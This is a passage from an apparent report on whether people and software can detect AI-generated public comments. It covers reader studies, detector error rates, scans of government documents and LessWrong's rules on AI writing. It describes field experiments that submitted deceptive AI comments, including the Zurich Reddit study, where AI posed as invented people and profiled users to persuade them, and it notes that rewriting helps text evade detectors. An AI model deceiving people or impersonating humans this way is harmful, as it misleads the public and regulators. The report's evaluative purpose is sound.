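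That study is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were primitive and few of the participants could have had much practice. Russell and colleagues looked for readers who had more. They collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines, and had models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all current when their study began or released during it.

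In the first batch of 60 articles, four readers who rarely used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, identified 57% of the AI-generated articles and mislabelled just over half of the human ones as AI-generated. Five readers who often used models for writing identified 93% of the AI-generated articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of all 300 articles. It remained accurate when the researchers had a model paraphrase the articles, and even when they gave o1-pro a list of the readers' clues to avoid.

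When one of the inexperienced readers judges a text to be AI-generated, that judgement multiplies the odds of AI authorship by about 1.1, compared with more than 20 for one of the experienced readers on the same batch. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident, rating their certainty at 4.03 out of 5, against 4.39 for the experienced readers. An agency therefore can't identify its accurate readers by asking how confident they are.

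Russell and colleagues did not choose their five readers at random. After one reader did almost perfectly in a first trial, they recruited four more with a similar background. All four also did well, which is encouraging, but such a small, selected group doesn't establish that frequent users in general would. Individual readers were less consistent than the group's vote. One came to treat slang and contractions as signs of human writing, and then missed all 30 articles that o1-pro had written to evade detection. Another mistook 30% of the human-written articles for AI-generated ones in the batch that included Claude's articles. The vote worked partly because the readers paid attention to different things, such as invented names or the sound of quotations, so their errors seldom coincided.

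More recent tests have mostly used ordinary readers. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) covers 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people on news text from six families of models, and finds that they did no better than chance, though readers who reported relevant expertise did better. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which used older models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, readers recognised 58.6% of fake AI-generated news stories as machine-written but only 44.6% of truthful ones. Perhaps they were taking falsehood as a sign of AI. If so, they would easily mistake a sensible AI-generated comment on a proposed rule for a human one.

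Professional readers don't seem to have much of an advantage unless they use the tools. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic passages and 64% of human ones. At those rates, a lecturer's judgement that a passage is AI-generated would multiply the odds that it is by about 1.6.

The two kinds of text can be distinguished, although *Can Humans Tell?* concludes from these results that they can't. Russell's five readers could do it, and by late 2026 so could software, according to tests on tens of thousands of documents that Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text*. Most people don't know how to recognise the differences. No test of human readers appears to have covered the models released in the second half of 2026, so nobody knows whether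 practised readers can still tell the difference.

### Readers who had no warning

In all of those experiments, the readers knew that some of the text might be AI-generated. An official reading public comments is usually not told this. Three field tests come closer to that situation, and all of them involved deceiving people.

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes the earliest case. In October 2019, as a Harvard undergraduate, he sent 1,001 AI-generated comments to the federal Medicaid agency about Idaho's plan to attach work requirements to the health programme. He had trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states. Its output was too unreliable to submit unchecked, so he read about 2,000 of its comments and discarded roughly half. His program filed the rest over four days. His comments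 made up 55% of the 1,810 the agency received.

The agency's website accepted every comment. It stopped taking traffic from Weiss's laptop after 897 had gone through, but the program continued from other internet addresses. Weiss was testing whether the website would accept the comments, and we can learn little from it about whether readers would recognise them as AI-generated. He informed the agency on the first business day after comments closed, so officials may not have read them closely, or at all, before he withdrew them.

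He separately tested 108 online workers, who had been told to look for bots and had first passed a short test on obvious examples. They were right 49.63% of the time, labelling 31% of the bot's comments and 33% of the human comments as written by a bot. Many of the people they misjudged had made typing errors or written in capitals. Several had left in the words "[Insert Comment Here]", probably from a campaign's form. Today a reader might well take that as proof that someone had used a chatbot carelessly.

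Weiss had tagged each comment so the agency could remove it, and Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney advised him on the ethics. The agency later said it had added safeguards to its comment system in response, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023).

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a similar test on politicians, sending 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators across the United States. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a successor to Weiss's model, wrote others. Their results, published in 2023, show that the legislators' offices replied to about one email in six. They answered the AI-generated emails about two percentage points less often than the student-written ones, a gap Kreps and Kriner considered real but small.

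Staff may have replied without believing the letter was genuine, since many offices send a standard acknowledgement to everybody. The gap may also have arisen because the AI-generated letters were a little worse, rather than because staff were suspicious. But if staff were screening out machine-written mail, the gap should have been far bigger. The objection to the experiment is that thousands of offices spent time on constituents who did not exist, without having agreed to take part. Its defenders can reply that legislators who expected such letters would have read them differently, which would have ruined the test.

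From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-generated comments, but the researchers did not disclose theirs. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For others, a second model used the earlier posts of the person being answered to guess that person's age, sex and politics.

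In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that these comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones did, and that no user had said they suspected AI had written them. The lack of stated suspicion is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the forum discourages users from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith, so anyone with doubts had a reason to keep quiet. It is still useful evidence, because many users of the forum read closely in order to disagree, and the models were far better than GPT-2.

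The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025. They complained that the researchers had manipulated people discussing personal and painful subjects, and that nobody had consented. The researchers answered that they had checked each comment for harm and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems could be. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. The moderators seem to have the stronger case, because the researchers could have learned a good deal about persuasion from volunteers, without inventing a rape survivor.

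### Short comments on AI policy

None of these studies used comments on AI policy. The closest match in length and form is probably *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which concerns people who paste chatbot answers into paid online surveys. Human raters suspected 24 of the 35 participants whom separate checks had flagged for AI use, and another 6 whom the checks had not flagged. If the checks were right, the raters caught about two thirds of the AI users. The study attributes this success mainly to participants not trying to hide their AI use, whereas a campaign that wanted to fool an agency would try harder to hide it.

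Short comments also give a practised reader fewer clues. Russell's readers relied on whole-article features such as formulaic endings, quotations that all sounded alike and a general lack of surprise. A comment of 80 words may have no quotations and no real ending. Russell and colleagues say they can make no claims about social media posts, and their results probably apply better to long submissions in AI dockets than to short ones.

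Mixed authorship is a further difficulty. Each article in Russell's test was supposed to be by either a professional journalist or a model, but many AI policy comments probably fall in between, such as a researcher's argument that a model has tidied up. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned about half of them that a detector would scan the result. Judges compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose which was "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. The warned writers may have contributed more to the text themselves, but with so few writers, a couple of distinctive ones could have produced the whole effect.

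An agency that wanted to use human readers would do best to have several frequent users of language models vote on each comment, as Russell and colleagues did. They paid each reader $2 per text. At that rate, five readers for all 10,068 published responses to the AI Action Plan request would cost about $100,000, and more for the 15-page responses. A government could afford that, but errors are a bigger worry. Voting together, the five readers in the study didn't misidentify any of 150 human articles as AI-generated, but that result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 2%. Across 10,068 responses, a 2% rate could mean wrongly accusing around 200 people of not having written their own comments.

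## What detection software finds, and how far to trust it

Software could scan all 10,068 published responses to the AI Action Plan request for roughly $230, compared with about $100,000 for five human readers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram, the cheapest of the three commercial detectors they tested, charges an average of about two cents a passage. The value of a scan would depend on how often the detector is wrong about comments like these.

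### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one of the likelier ones. The same model can also be used to calculate the probability of each word in a finished text. AI-generated text tends to be highly predictable, while people more often choose words to which the model gives a low probability. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable.

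Low perplexity alone is poor evidence that AI wrote a text. "I am writing to express my strong opposition to the proposed rule" is very predictable, but people began letters that way long before ChatGPT.

DetectGPT, a method from 2023, looks for what Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, call curvature. The software makes many copies of the text, changes a few phrases in each, and has a model calculate the log-probability of every version. The score is

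score = log-probability of the original − average log-probability of the altered copies

If a model wrote the text, its wording is already highly probable under that model, so almost any change makes it less probable. The original might have a log probability of −200 and the altered copies an average of −215, for a score of 15. If a person wrote the text, some changes make it less probable and others more, so the original might have a log probability of −260 and the copies an average of −262, for a score of only 2.

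Binoculars, a later method, adjusts for unusual subjects. A comment on surety bonds for satellites is full of words that are hard for any model to predict, so it can look human even when a chatbot wrote it. Binoculars uses two similar models. It measures how poorly one model predicts the text, then divides that by how poorly the same model predicts the other model's predictions at each point in the text. The second number estimates how unpredictable the subject itself makes the text. A low ratio means the wording is more predictable than expected for the subject, which points to AI.

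Neither method needs examples of AI writing, but both can fail when the model used for detection differs from the one that wrote the text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used Fast-DetectGPT, a faster relative of DetectGPT, on Reddit comments and could reliably detect only text from GPT-4o. This is a problem for detecting AI-written comments on proposed rules, because people use whichever chatbot they have.

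### Learning from examples

A classifier learns from a large collection of texts labelled as human or AI-written. Pangram is a neural network trained this way. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested it in 2026, Pangram does not use perplexity, and its maker credits its low false positive rate to repeated "hard-negative mining". The developers look for human texts that the classifier wrongly calls AI-generated, add them to the training examples and train it again. Pangram divides a long document into overlapping windows and scores each one, so it can report, for example, that a third of a filing looks AI-generated.

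It is hard to find out why a neural network flagged a particular text. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built a simpler classifier that anyone can check by hand. Each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, has a weight. The program adds up the weights in a text, plus a constant, and calls the text AI-generated if the total is zero or more. A word's starting weight is

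(count in AI text − count in human text) / (count in AI text + count in human text)

A word that appears 30 times in the AI examples and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. A word found only in the human examples starts at −1. Training then repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the number of mistakes. Suvanto and colleagues print one AI-generated paragraph with its weights marked. Its total of about 13.6 came from many words and word pairs, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, and no single one decided the result.

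### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the company running a model builds into its output. In the best-known scheme, the software uses each word and a key to split the vocabulary into two lists that look random, then nudges the model towards choosing its next word from one of them. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who has the key can recreate the lists and count the favoured words.

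If half the vocabulary is on the favoured list at each word, a human text of 200 words will contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. A text with 140 of them is almost certainly watermarked. A 25-word comment with the same 70% rate would have 17 or 18 favoured words instead of the expected 12 or 13, and about one human comment in 40 would reach that rate by chance.

The bigger problem is that watermarks work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. The researchers who have scanned parliamentary and government documents used classifiers instead.

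### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly calls AI-generated, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-generated texts that it catches.

Jabarian and Imas measured both on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four models that were current in 2025. The passages ranged from product reviews to extracts from novels, which makes it possible to see how length affects the false positive rate:

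| Human text | Average length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, shortest only | Under 50 words | 1.9% | 3.0% | Rejected some texts as too short |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Blog posts | 199 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
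| Novel extracts | 967 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

At the settings used for every row except the first, Pangram missed at most 2% of the AI-generated passages in any category, Originality.ai at most about 5%, and GPTZero at most 7%.

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy. A detector gives each text a score, and the user decides how high a score counts as AI. Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off that worked best for each detector and type of text, then reported error rates on the same passages they had used to choose it. An agency would not know in advance which cut-off was best for the comments it receives. With a fixed cut-off halfway up the scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI-generated ones, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai flagged about 0.1% of the human passages at that setting but missed 37%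 of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

They also tested an older, free detector trained on the output of GPT-2. At the halfway cut-off, it labelled 95% of the human passages AI-generated. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a similar spread in a test by a writers' organisation, in which some products recognised every human text and others got every one wrong. A report that a detector flagged a text therefore means very little unless it names the detector.

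A newer test by Epoch AI used the versions of the same three commercial detectors available in June 2026, on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and the AI-generated ones from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. No detector missed more than 1% of the passages that models wrote from a plain request.

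Rewriting AI-generated text generally makes detectors less accurate. Epoch AI did not test rewriting, but the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages that models had written from the start in imitation of a particular author. The misses were heavily concentrated in scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter of the imitations or slightly more. Long policy submissions are probably more like scientific papers than short stories.

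Neither test included human drafts that a model had edited. This is a serious gap, since much of the AI use in policy comments is probably of this kind. Jabarian and Imas think institutions might reasonably treat light and heavy uses of AI differently, but a single verdict of "AI" or "human" doesn't separate them. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes give a verdict of "mixed", which may help, but Epoch AI had no mixed passages to check it against.

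Pangram could make no errors on this test and still have a false positive rate above zero. If its true rate were 0.6%, it would have about a 5% chance of classifying 495 independent passages without a mistake. These passages were not independent, because each author supplied five of them, so the upper limit should be a little higher than 0.6%. In a docket the size of the Action Plan's, a 0.6% rate would mean around 60 wrongly flagged people.

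Pangram's own *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a much lower false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 overall, though the rate is higher for some kinds of text, such as recipes (0.23%). The overall figure may well be accurate, but neither independent test was large enough to confirm it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need to run about 30,000 human-written texts through the detector without any errors.

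### People writing in a second language

The best-known complaint about detectors is that they are biased against people who learned English as a second language. It dates from a 2023 study in which detectors labelled as AI-generated more than half of a set of essays by students who weren't native English speakers, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* OpenAI gave the possible effect on such students as one reason for not releasing its own detector.

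Many detectors of that period relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Someone writing in a second language often uses a smaller vocabulary and familiar sentence patterns, which makes the text more predictable, so the detectors mistook it for AI-generated text.

The 2023 figure no longer describes the leading detectors well. Pangram works differently, and newer tests found false positive rates of a few percent at most, even on short texts. But those tests used different groups of writers. Epoch AI chose established writers, and Jabarian and Imas did not report results for non-native writers separately. A low average can hide a high rate in a small group. If 5% of commenters were writing in a second language and a detector wrongly flagged 10% of them, those errors would add only half a percentage point to the overall rate. An agency that wants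 to use a detector on comments from abroad, or from immigrants, should first test it on non-native writers.

Even a detector that made no mistakes could flag these writers more often than others, because they have more reason to ask a model for help with their English.

### One comment and a whole docket

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 10% are AI-generated, and scans them with a detector with 90% sensitivity. The detector catches 900 of the 1,000 AI-generated comments. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so about one flag in eleven is wrong. If the rate is 10%, it flags 900 human-written comments, and half of its flags are wrong.

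The result also depends on the base rate, as it does with stylistic tells. If only 100 of the 10,000 comments were AI-generated, the better of those detectors would flag 90 of them along with 99 human ones. An official relying on it would be wrong about just over half of the comments it flagged.

An estimate for the whole docket is easier, because the official doesn't need to know which flags are wrong, only roughly how many. The flagged share is made up of the AI-generated comments that the detector caught and the human comments that it got wrong:

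flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of the comments in a docket and catches 90% of the AI-generated ones. If its false positive rate is 1%, the estimated share of AI-generated comments is 0.04 divided by 0.89, or about 4.5%. If the rate is 4%, which is what Epoch AI found for Originality.ai, the estimate is 0.01 divided by 0.86, or about 1.2%. At 5%, the flags would be no evidence that any comments were AI-generated. Readers therefore can't tell whether a headline that 5% of comments "were AI" is close to correct unless they know the false positive rate.

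Sensitivity matters less when few comments are AI-generated. In the first case, assuming 70% sensitivity instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 4.5% to 5.8%. Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody has a collection of real comments known to be AI-generated. Researchers have to generate their own, and a campaign may have used other models or instructions.

The false positive rate is easier to measure, because comments filed before late 2022 are almost all human. An agency can run the detector on old comments of the same kind and count every flag as an error. If the detector flagged 10 out of 1,000 old comments, its false positive rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%. For the docket with 5% flagged, the estimated share of AI-generated comments would then lie between about 3.6% and 5.0%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

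This subtraction can't be done for one person. A woman whose comment is among the 90 wrong flags gets the same verdict as the 900 people who sent AI-generated ones, and nothing in the score distinguishes her from them. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions decide what false positive rate they can tolerate, then set the cut-off to meet it. This is sensible, and Pangram still caught about 99% of most models' text when they set the limit at 1 in 10,000. But they tested 1,992 human passages, too few to really verify a limit that strict, because a single error would have been a rate of 1 in 1,992.

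### Comments to the Federal Communications Commission

A small scan of public comments found very little AI writing. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* covers 144 comments in two proceedings, 61 on moving the telephone network to internet technology and 83 on satellite licensing. Pangram classified 131 of them, or 91%, as fully human-written. It found some sign of AI in the other 13 and called two of those fully AI-generated. (The institute had Claude Opus 4.6 write the article about all this, and says so at the top.)

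Two out of 144 is 1.4%, but the sample is so small that the share in similar proceedings could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The institute cautions that the comments came mostly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and that a campaign to fake public support would be more likely to appear in a docket that attracts the general public.

Pangram divided a filing from Embratel TVSAT, a Brazilian satellite company, into 17 windows. The first seven, which included the company's background and its arguments on foreign ownership and licence milestones, all scored 4% or less. Most of the later ones scored above 50%, and a numbered list of proposals on reporting satellite positions reached 79%. The institute thinks lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used a model for the more routine sections.

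That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The company's staff may have drafted some sections in Portuguese and had a model translate them. Routine regulatory prose may also cause more false positives, as recipes do in Pangram's own figures, although the section on surety bonds was also routine and scored only 3%. In any of these cases, counting the filing as an AI-generated comment would be misleading.

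### What officials and politicians write

The larger scans cover text by governments and parliaments rather than by the public. They are still useful, partly because they include documents from before ChatGPT, which help check the detector's accuracy.

Suvanto and colleagues trained their classifier on 1,400 human texts and 1,400 AI-generated ones for each of two countries. They then applied it to 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions by members of the Swedish Parliament, all from 2021 or later. When they classified each text as a whole, the share flagged as AI-generated rose from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26 in Sweden, and from 0.13% in 2021 to 2.1% in the first four months of 2026 in Britain.

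They also classified the texts paragraph by paragraph, ignoring doubtful cases, and counted a text if at least one paragraph looked AI-generated:

| | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, whole text flagged | 0.13% | 2.1% |
| UK, at least one paragraph flagged | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, whole text flagged | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph flagged | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The early figures are nearly all false positives, so they can serve as the false-positive rate in the formula. With an assumed sensitivity of 90%, the latest British paragraph figure becomes about 15% and the Swedish one about 9.5%. The corrections are small because the classifier made few mistakes on the older texts.

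The Swedish trend is more convincing. Britain produces about 800 of these statements a year, so 2.1% of four months' worth is probably only five or six documents. The British paragraph figure also rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. That rise may have been chance, or politicians' language may have drifted away from the 2014–2020 texts used as examples of human writing to train the classifier. Drift of that size might explain part of the 15.5%, but not all of it. Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts for the names of popular chatbots and related terms, checked the matches by hand, and found that none disclosed any use of a language model.

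Atkinson and O'Bryan ran Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. They measured the average share of each document's text that looked AI-generated, not the share of documents flagged. Every source was close to zero in 2021. By early 2026, the average was 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, with wide error ranges (1–11% and 2–12%). Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal.

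In the United States, the highest figures came from *Military Review*, an army journal, at 10%, and from news items by the defence research agency DARPA, at 8%. The DARPA figure could easily be due to chance, because only 13 items were available for 2026. Federal Register documents that mentioned AI showed no signal, and neither did releases from the White House science office, though there were only five of those in 2026. In China, the regulator that writes many of the rules for generative AI had one of the highest figures, 13%, but Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that there is little independent evidence of Pangram's accuracy in Chinese. Pangram provided part of their funding, although the near-zero results for 2021 are a check that the funding could not easily have affected.

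Pew Research Center used a version of Pangram called Open Pangram to scan 490,000 English-language web pages of all kinds for signs of AI authorship. It flagged 9.35% of .com pages and 0.76% of .gov pages in January 2026, compared with 1.09% and 0.41% in January 2021, before ChatGPT. If the 2021 rates are treated as false-positive rates and the detector's sensitivity is 90%, the formula barely changes the 2026 share for .com pages, to about 9.3%, but halves the share for .gov pages, to about 0.4%. The .gov rate also varies a lot from one period to the next, so there may have been hardly any increase.

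### The AI Action Plan docket

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many of the 10,068 responses to the AI Action Plan request were AI-generated. Several groups have studied the responses for other reasons, and their findings give some idea of the material a scan for AI-generated text would have to process.

*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, counted 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 93% of the total. Around 40% of those individuals gave no name or used an obvious pseudonym. About 95% of the individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many of these discussed AI's effects on artists. Over 90% of the individual submissions were extremely short, negative in tone and without substantive proposals. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 submissions from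 organisations, which exactly matches the number of non-individual submissions in IFP's total.

More than 8,300 of the responses are therefore very short, and detectors do worst on short texts. If people wrote all of them and the error rates were the same as for the Amazon reviews of under 50 words, Pangram would wrongly flag about 160 and GPTZero about 250. A scan that flagged 3% of them might therefore have found almost no AI-generated text. Using names to contact respondents and check wouldn't help much either, because about 3,700 people did not give one.

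Organised letters cause another difficulty. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets about AI to study what evidence commenters cite. They set aside 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, then removed copies and near-copies of campaign letters from the rest. In one pair they print, both letters begin "I am an everyday American" and attack OpenAI and Google for seeking special treatment under copyright law. The letters are nearly word for word the same, except that the writer is a skilled artist in the animation industry in one and the owner of a small business serving the entertainment industry in the other.

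Nothing about this pair suggests that a language model was involved, since people could easily have filled in their own details in a form letter. But a detector tends to classify every copy of a letter the same way. If it wrongly flagged one template that 500 people had signed as AI-generated, the estimate for a docket of this size would rise by five percentage points. Anyone scanning the docket would need to group near-identical letters first and count each template once. NITRD's official collection, *Comments Received in Response to* the request, leaves out "duplicative" submissions, but the page does not define the word, so lightly varied letters may remain.

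The 755 submissions from organisations would be a better place to start, because they are mostly longer and even a false positive rate of 0.6% would wrongly flag only four or five of them. The results would be less interesting, though. People worry less about a trade association's lawyers drafting with a chatbot than about short letters from apparently ordinary people, for which the software is least reliable.

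### NIST's docket on AI agents

The comments on NIST's January 2026 request about securing AI agents are easier to scan. NIST took them through regulations.gov, and many of the substantive ones are long documents from identifiable organisations. The Technology Policy Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and several trade associations among those who filed in March. There seems to be no published estimate of the AI-generated share of these comments either, and the abstract of the official summary by Riggs and colleagues does not mention AI-generated comments.

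These filers resemble the companies and trade groups in the FCC proceedings, so a reasonable guess is that, as in those proceedings, few of the comments are wholly AI-generated and some are partly AI-written. That guess could be wrong, because people who build AI agents are probably more willing than telephone companies to let one draft a filing, and the institute's count leaves out most of the docket. With a false positive rate of 1%, a scan of all 930 or so comments would wrongly flag about nine, few enough for someone to contact every flagged commenter and ask whether they used AI.

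## What happened when AI safety forums restricted AI-generated writing

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum already run detection software on posts that members submit. Both have published their rules on AI writing along with members' objections. Unlike agencies, their moderators can reject a post because it isn't good enough.

### LessWrong's first rules

LessWrong's moderators published a policy on AI writing in March 2025, after more and more submissions began to look AI-written. Members could use a language model as a writing or research assistant, but they had to add significant value, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and vouch for the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. The moderators also told members not to use "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant".

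The rules were looser for AI text that readers could not mistake for the member's own. A member could include a labeled, unedited chatbot transcript in a collapsible section, as long as the post made sense without it. A note at the top of the policy barred first-time writers from using any AI text.

Only the writer knew how long a post had taken to write, so the moderators had to judge by style. One moderator said style was very helpful because they spent only a few minutes on each new user's submission. But the moderator also said AI text had become a lot harder to recognise in the previous month or two.

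A moderator said the site was getting four or five AI-written posts a day and called them "very evidently much worse" than the others. A member asked how the moderators knew that better ones hadn't gone undetected. If moderators recognise AI text partly because it is bad, the AI text they know about will be worse than AI text in general.

Readers' votes didn't always match moderators' preferences. One member compared two of their own comments from the same discussion. The comment written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the comment written unaided had 1. A moderator preferred the unaided comment and thought the other might have earned a warning.

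When someone asked about people who use AI because of a mental disability, a moderator answered that the site made no exceptions for disability or for writing in a second language. The reason for using a model doesn't improve the text, and moderators would have to spend time checking whether each reason was genuine. A non-native speaker objected that their ideas were all their own but that they needed a model to check their grammar and technical terms, and couldn't guarantee the result wouldn't look like AI. A moderator found this sad but saw no workable alternative. Another non-native speaker asked the first to speak only for themselves, arguing that a writer could risk a few mistakes or ask a person to read the draft.

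### A lawyer's post on banning AGI

In September 2025 the rule about style caught a post on AI policy by Katalina Hernandez that was the second most upvoted of its week. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (Hernandez, 2025) criticised proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernandez argued that a law has to apply before the harm occurs, and that nobody would be left to enforce this one after extinction. She wanted the ban to name specific dangerous capabilities, with thresholds as exact as the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear agreements.

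A moderator called Kave commented that the post didn't break the letter of the policy, because Hernandez had clearly thought a great deal about the subject. But a lot of it appeared to Kave to be "verbatim LLM prose", which made it hard to trust what Hernandez said about her own experience. Kave's example was her statement that, as a lawyer, she couldn't overstate how badly such definitions fail. Someone reading that sentence in a model's draft would be more likely to think it sounded about right than someone typing it, who might notice that it was stronger than they meant and tone it down.

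Hernandez replied that the ideas and the hyperbole were her own. A reader of an earlier post had told her to be less verbose, so she had asked a model to trim and edit her text for people without legal training, and to write the summary at the top. She thought it "a bit unfair" to call the post LLM writing when a model had edited it but hadn't generated it.

She and Kave could both be right, because that kind of edit can leave much of the model's phrasing in a post whose argument is entirely the author's. One reader ran the text through a detector, which they didn't name, and it classed about 60% of the text as AI-written. A heavy edit by a model could produce the same figure as a draft the model wrote from notes.

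When another member asked what had looked artificial, readers pointed to the amount of bold text, bullets with bold headings, needless parentheses, groups of three and punchy sentences built around a colon. One of their examples was the sentence beginning "We don't have this luxury", which Hernandez said she had added without the model. Another member admitted to doing nearly everything on the list, and one reader who had noticed some AI-like phrasing considered the post "straight-up fine".

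Hernandez also argued that the rule unfairly disadvantaged legal and policy writers, because their prose already resembles AI prose, even more so after a model edits it. She is probably right, since the headings and bullets that readers objected to are standard in policy briefings. She said people at a recent policy meeting had recommended bullet points and emojis for social media posts, but when she used them, readers told her the posts looked AI-generated.

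Kave had commented publicly because such a popular post would set an example. If someone complained that a rejected post was no worse than hers, Kave wanted to be able to answer that hers had been "explicitly on the edge". But another member, Buck, had recently published a post written with AI help and received no such comment. Kave hadn't liked the writing in Buck's post but hadn't noticed the AI help, and took not noticing as a sign that the post was acceptable.

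Hernandez asked for a more precise written rule, so that moderation wouldn't look "vibes-based". Kave replied that LessWrong's moderators mostly decide case by case, which lets people dispute a particular decision without overturning a whole policy, though it probably makes moderation less consistent. Her complaint seems stronger, because two people could use a model in the same way and be treated differently if one of them writes in a lawyerly style.

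The episode did her limited harm. She hadn't broken any rule, her post stayed up, and much of the discussion was about how to ban AI. But she decided to stop using AI to edit her posts, even though she was nervous that her own style would sound odd. Kave suspected they disagreed on some substantive points but chose not to argue them under this post, so the dispute about style deprived her of at least one informed critic.

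### Labelled blocks and automatic rejection

In March 2026 the moderators of LessWrong replaced the one-minute rule. They admitted that forbidding AI style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they had enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". They called this bad and attributed it to choices they had made in setting up their moderation system.

The new rule sorts text by how much of the wording came from a model:

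| Must go in a labelled block | Can stay in the main text |
|---|---|
| Text a model wrote | Text a person wrote and a model lightly edited |
| Text a person wrote and a model substantially edited | Text a person wrote using facts, arguments or examples found with a model's help |
| Text a model wrote and a person edited | Computer code |

Each block names the model. LessWrong automatically rejects a post if it contains AI text outside a block or a labelled folded section and scores above a threshold on the site's detector. The moderators had already applied this check to newcomers. They extended it to established members and lowered the threshold, but did not disclose the new figure.

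Moderators insisted that the new rule forbade very little that the old one had allowed, and it did let members publish AI text openly. But it was stricter in practice for established members whom moderators had previously excused. Hernandez's post would probably have needed blocks, at least for the summary. If LessWrong's detector had also scored it at 60%, the site might have rejected it before anyone could vote.

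The table depends on the word "substantially", which the moderators defined in a footnote as "We'll know it when we see it." One of them later put the threshold somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. This is a usable guide, but readers who see only the final version can't apply it.

Members also argued about how the blocks should look. AI text appears in a slightly different font, with the model's name at the start and a small mark at the end. A moderator had made the design unobtrusive so that people would be willing to use it. Several readers couldn't tell where the AI text stopped. One nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule, because they hadn't noticed that the passage by Claude was in a block. Another moderator wanted the blocks to look more like quotations.

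A more visible label would help readers, but it would also give authors more reason to avoid the label. One member was happy with the blocks because "then I'll know who to ignore". An author who expects that reaction may instead edit the AI text until the detector no longer flags it.

### The EA Forum's automatic labels

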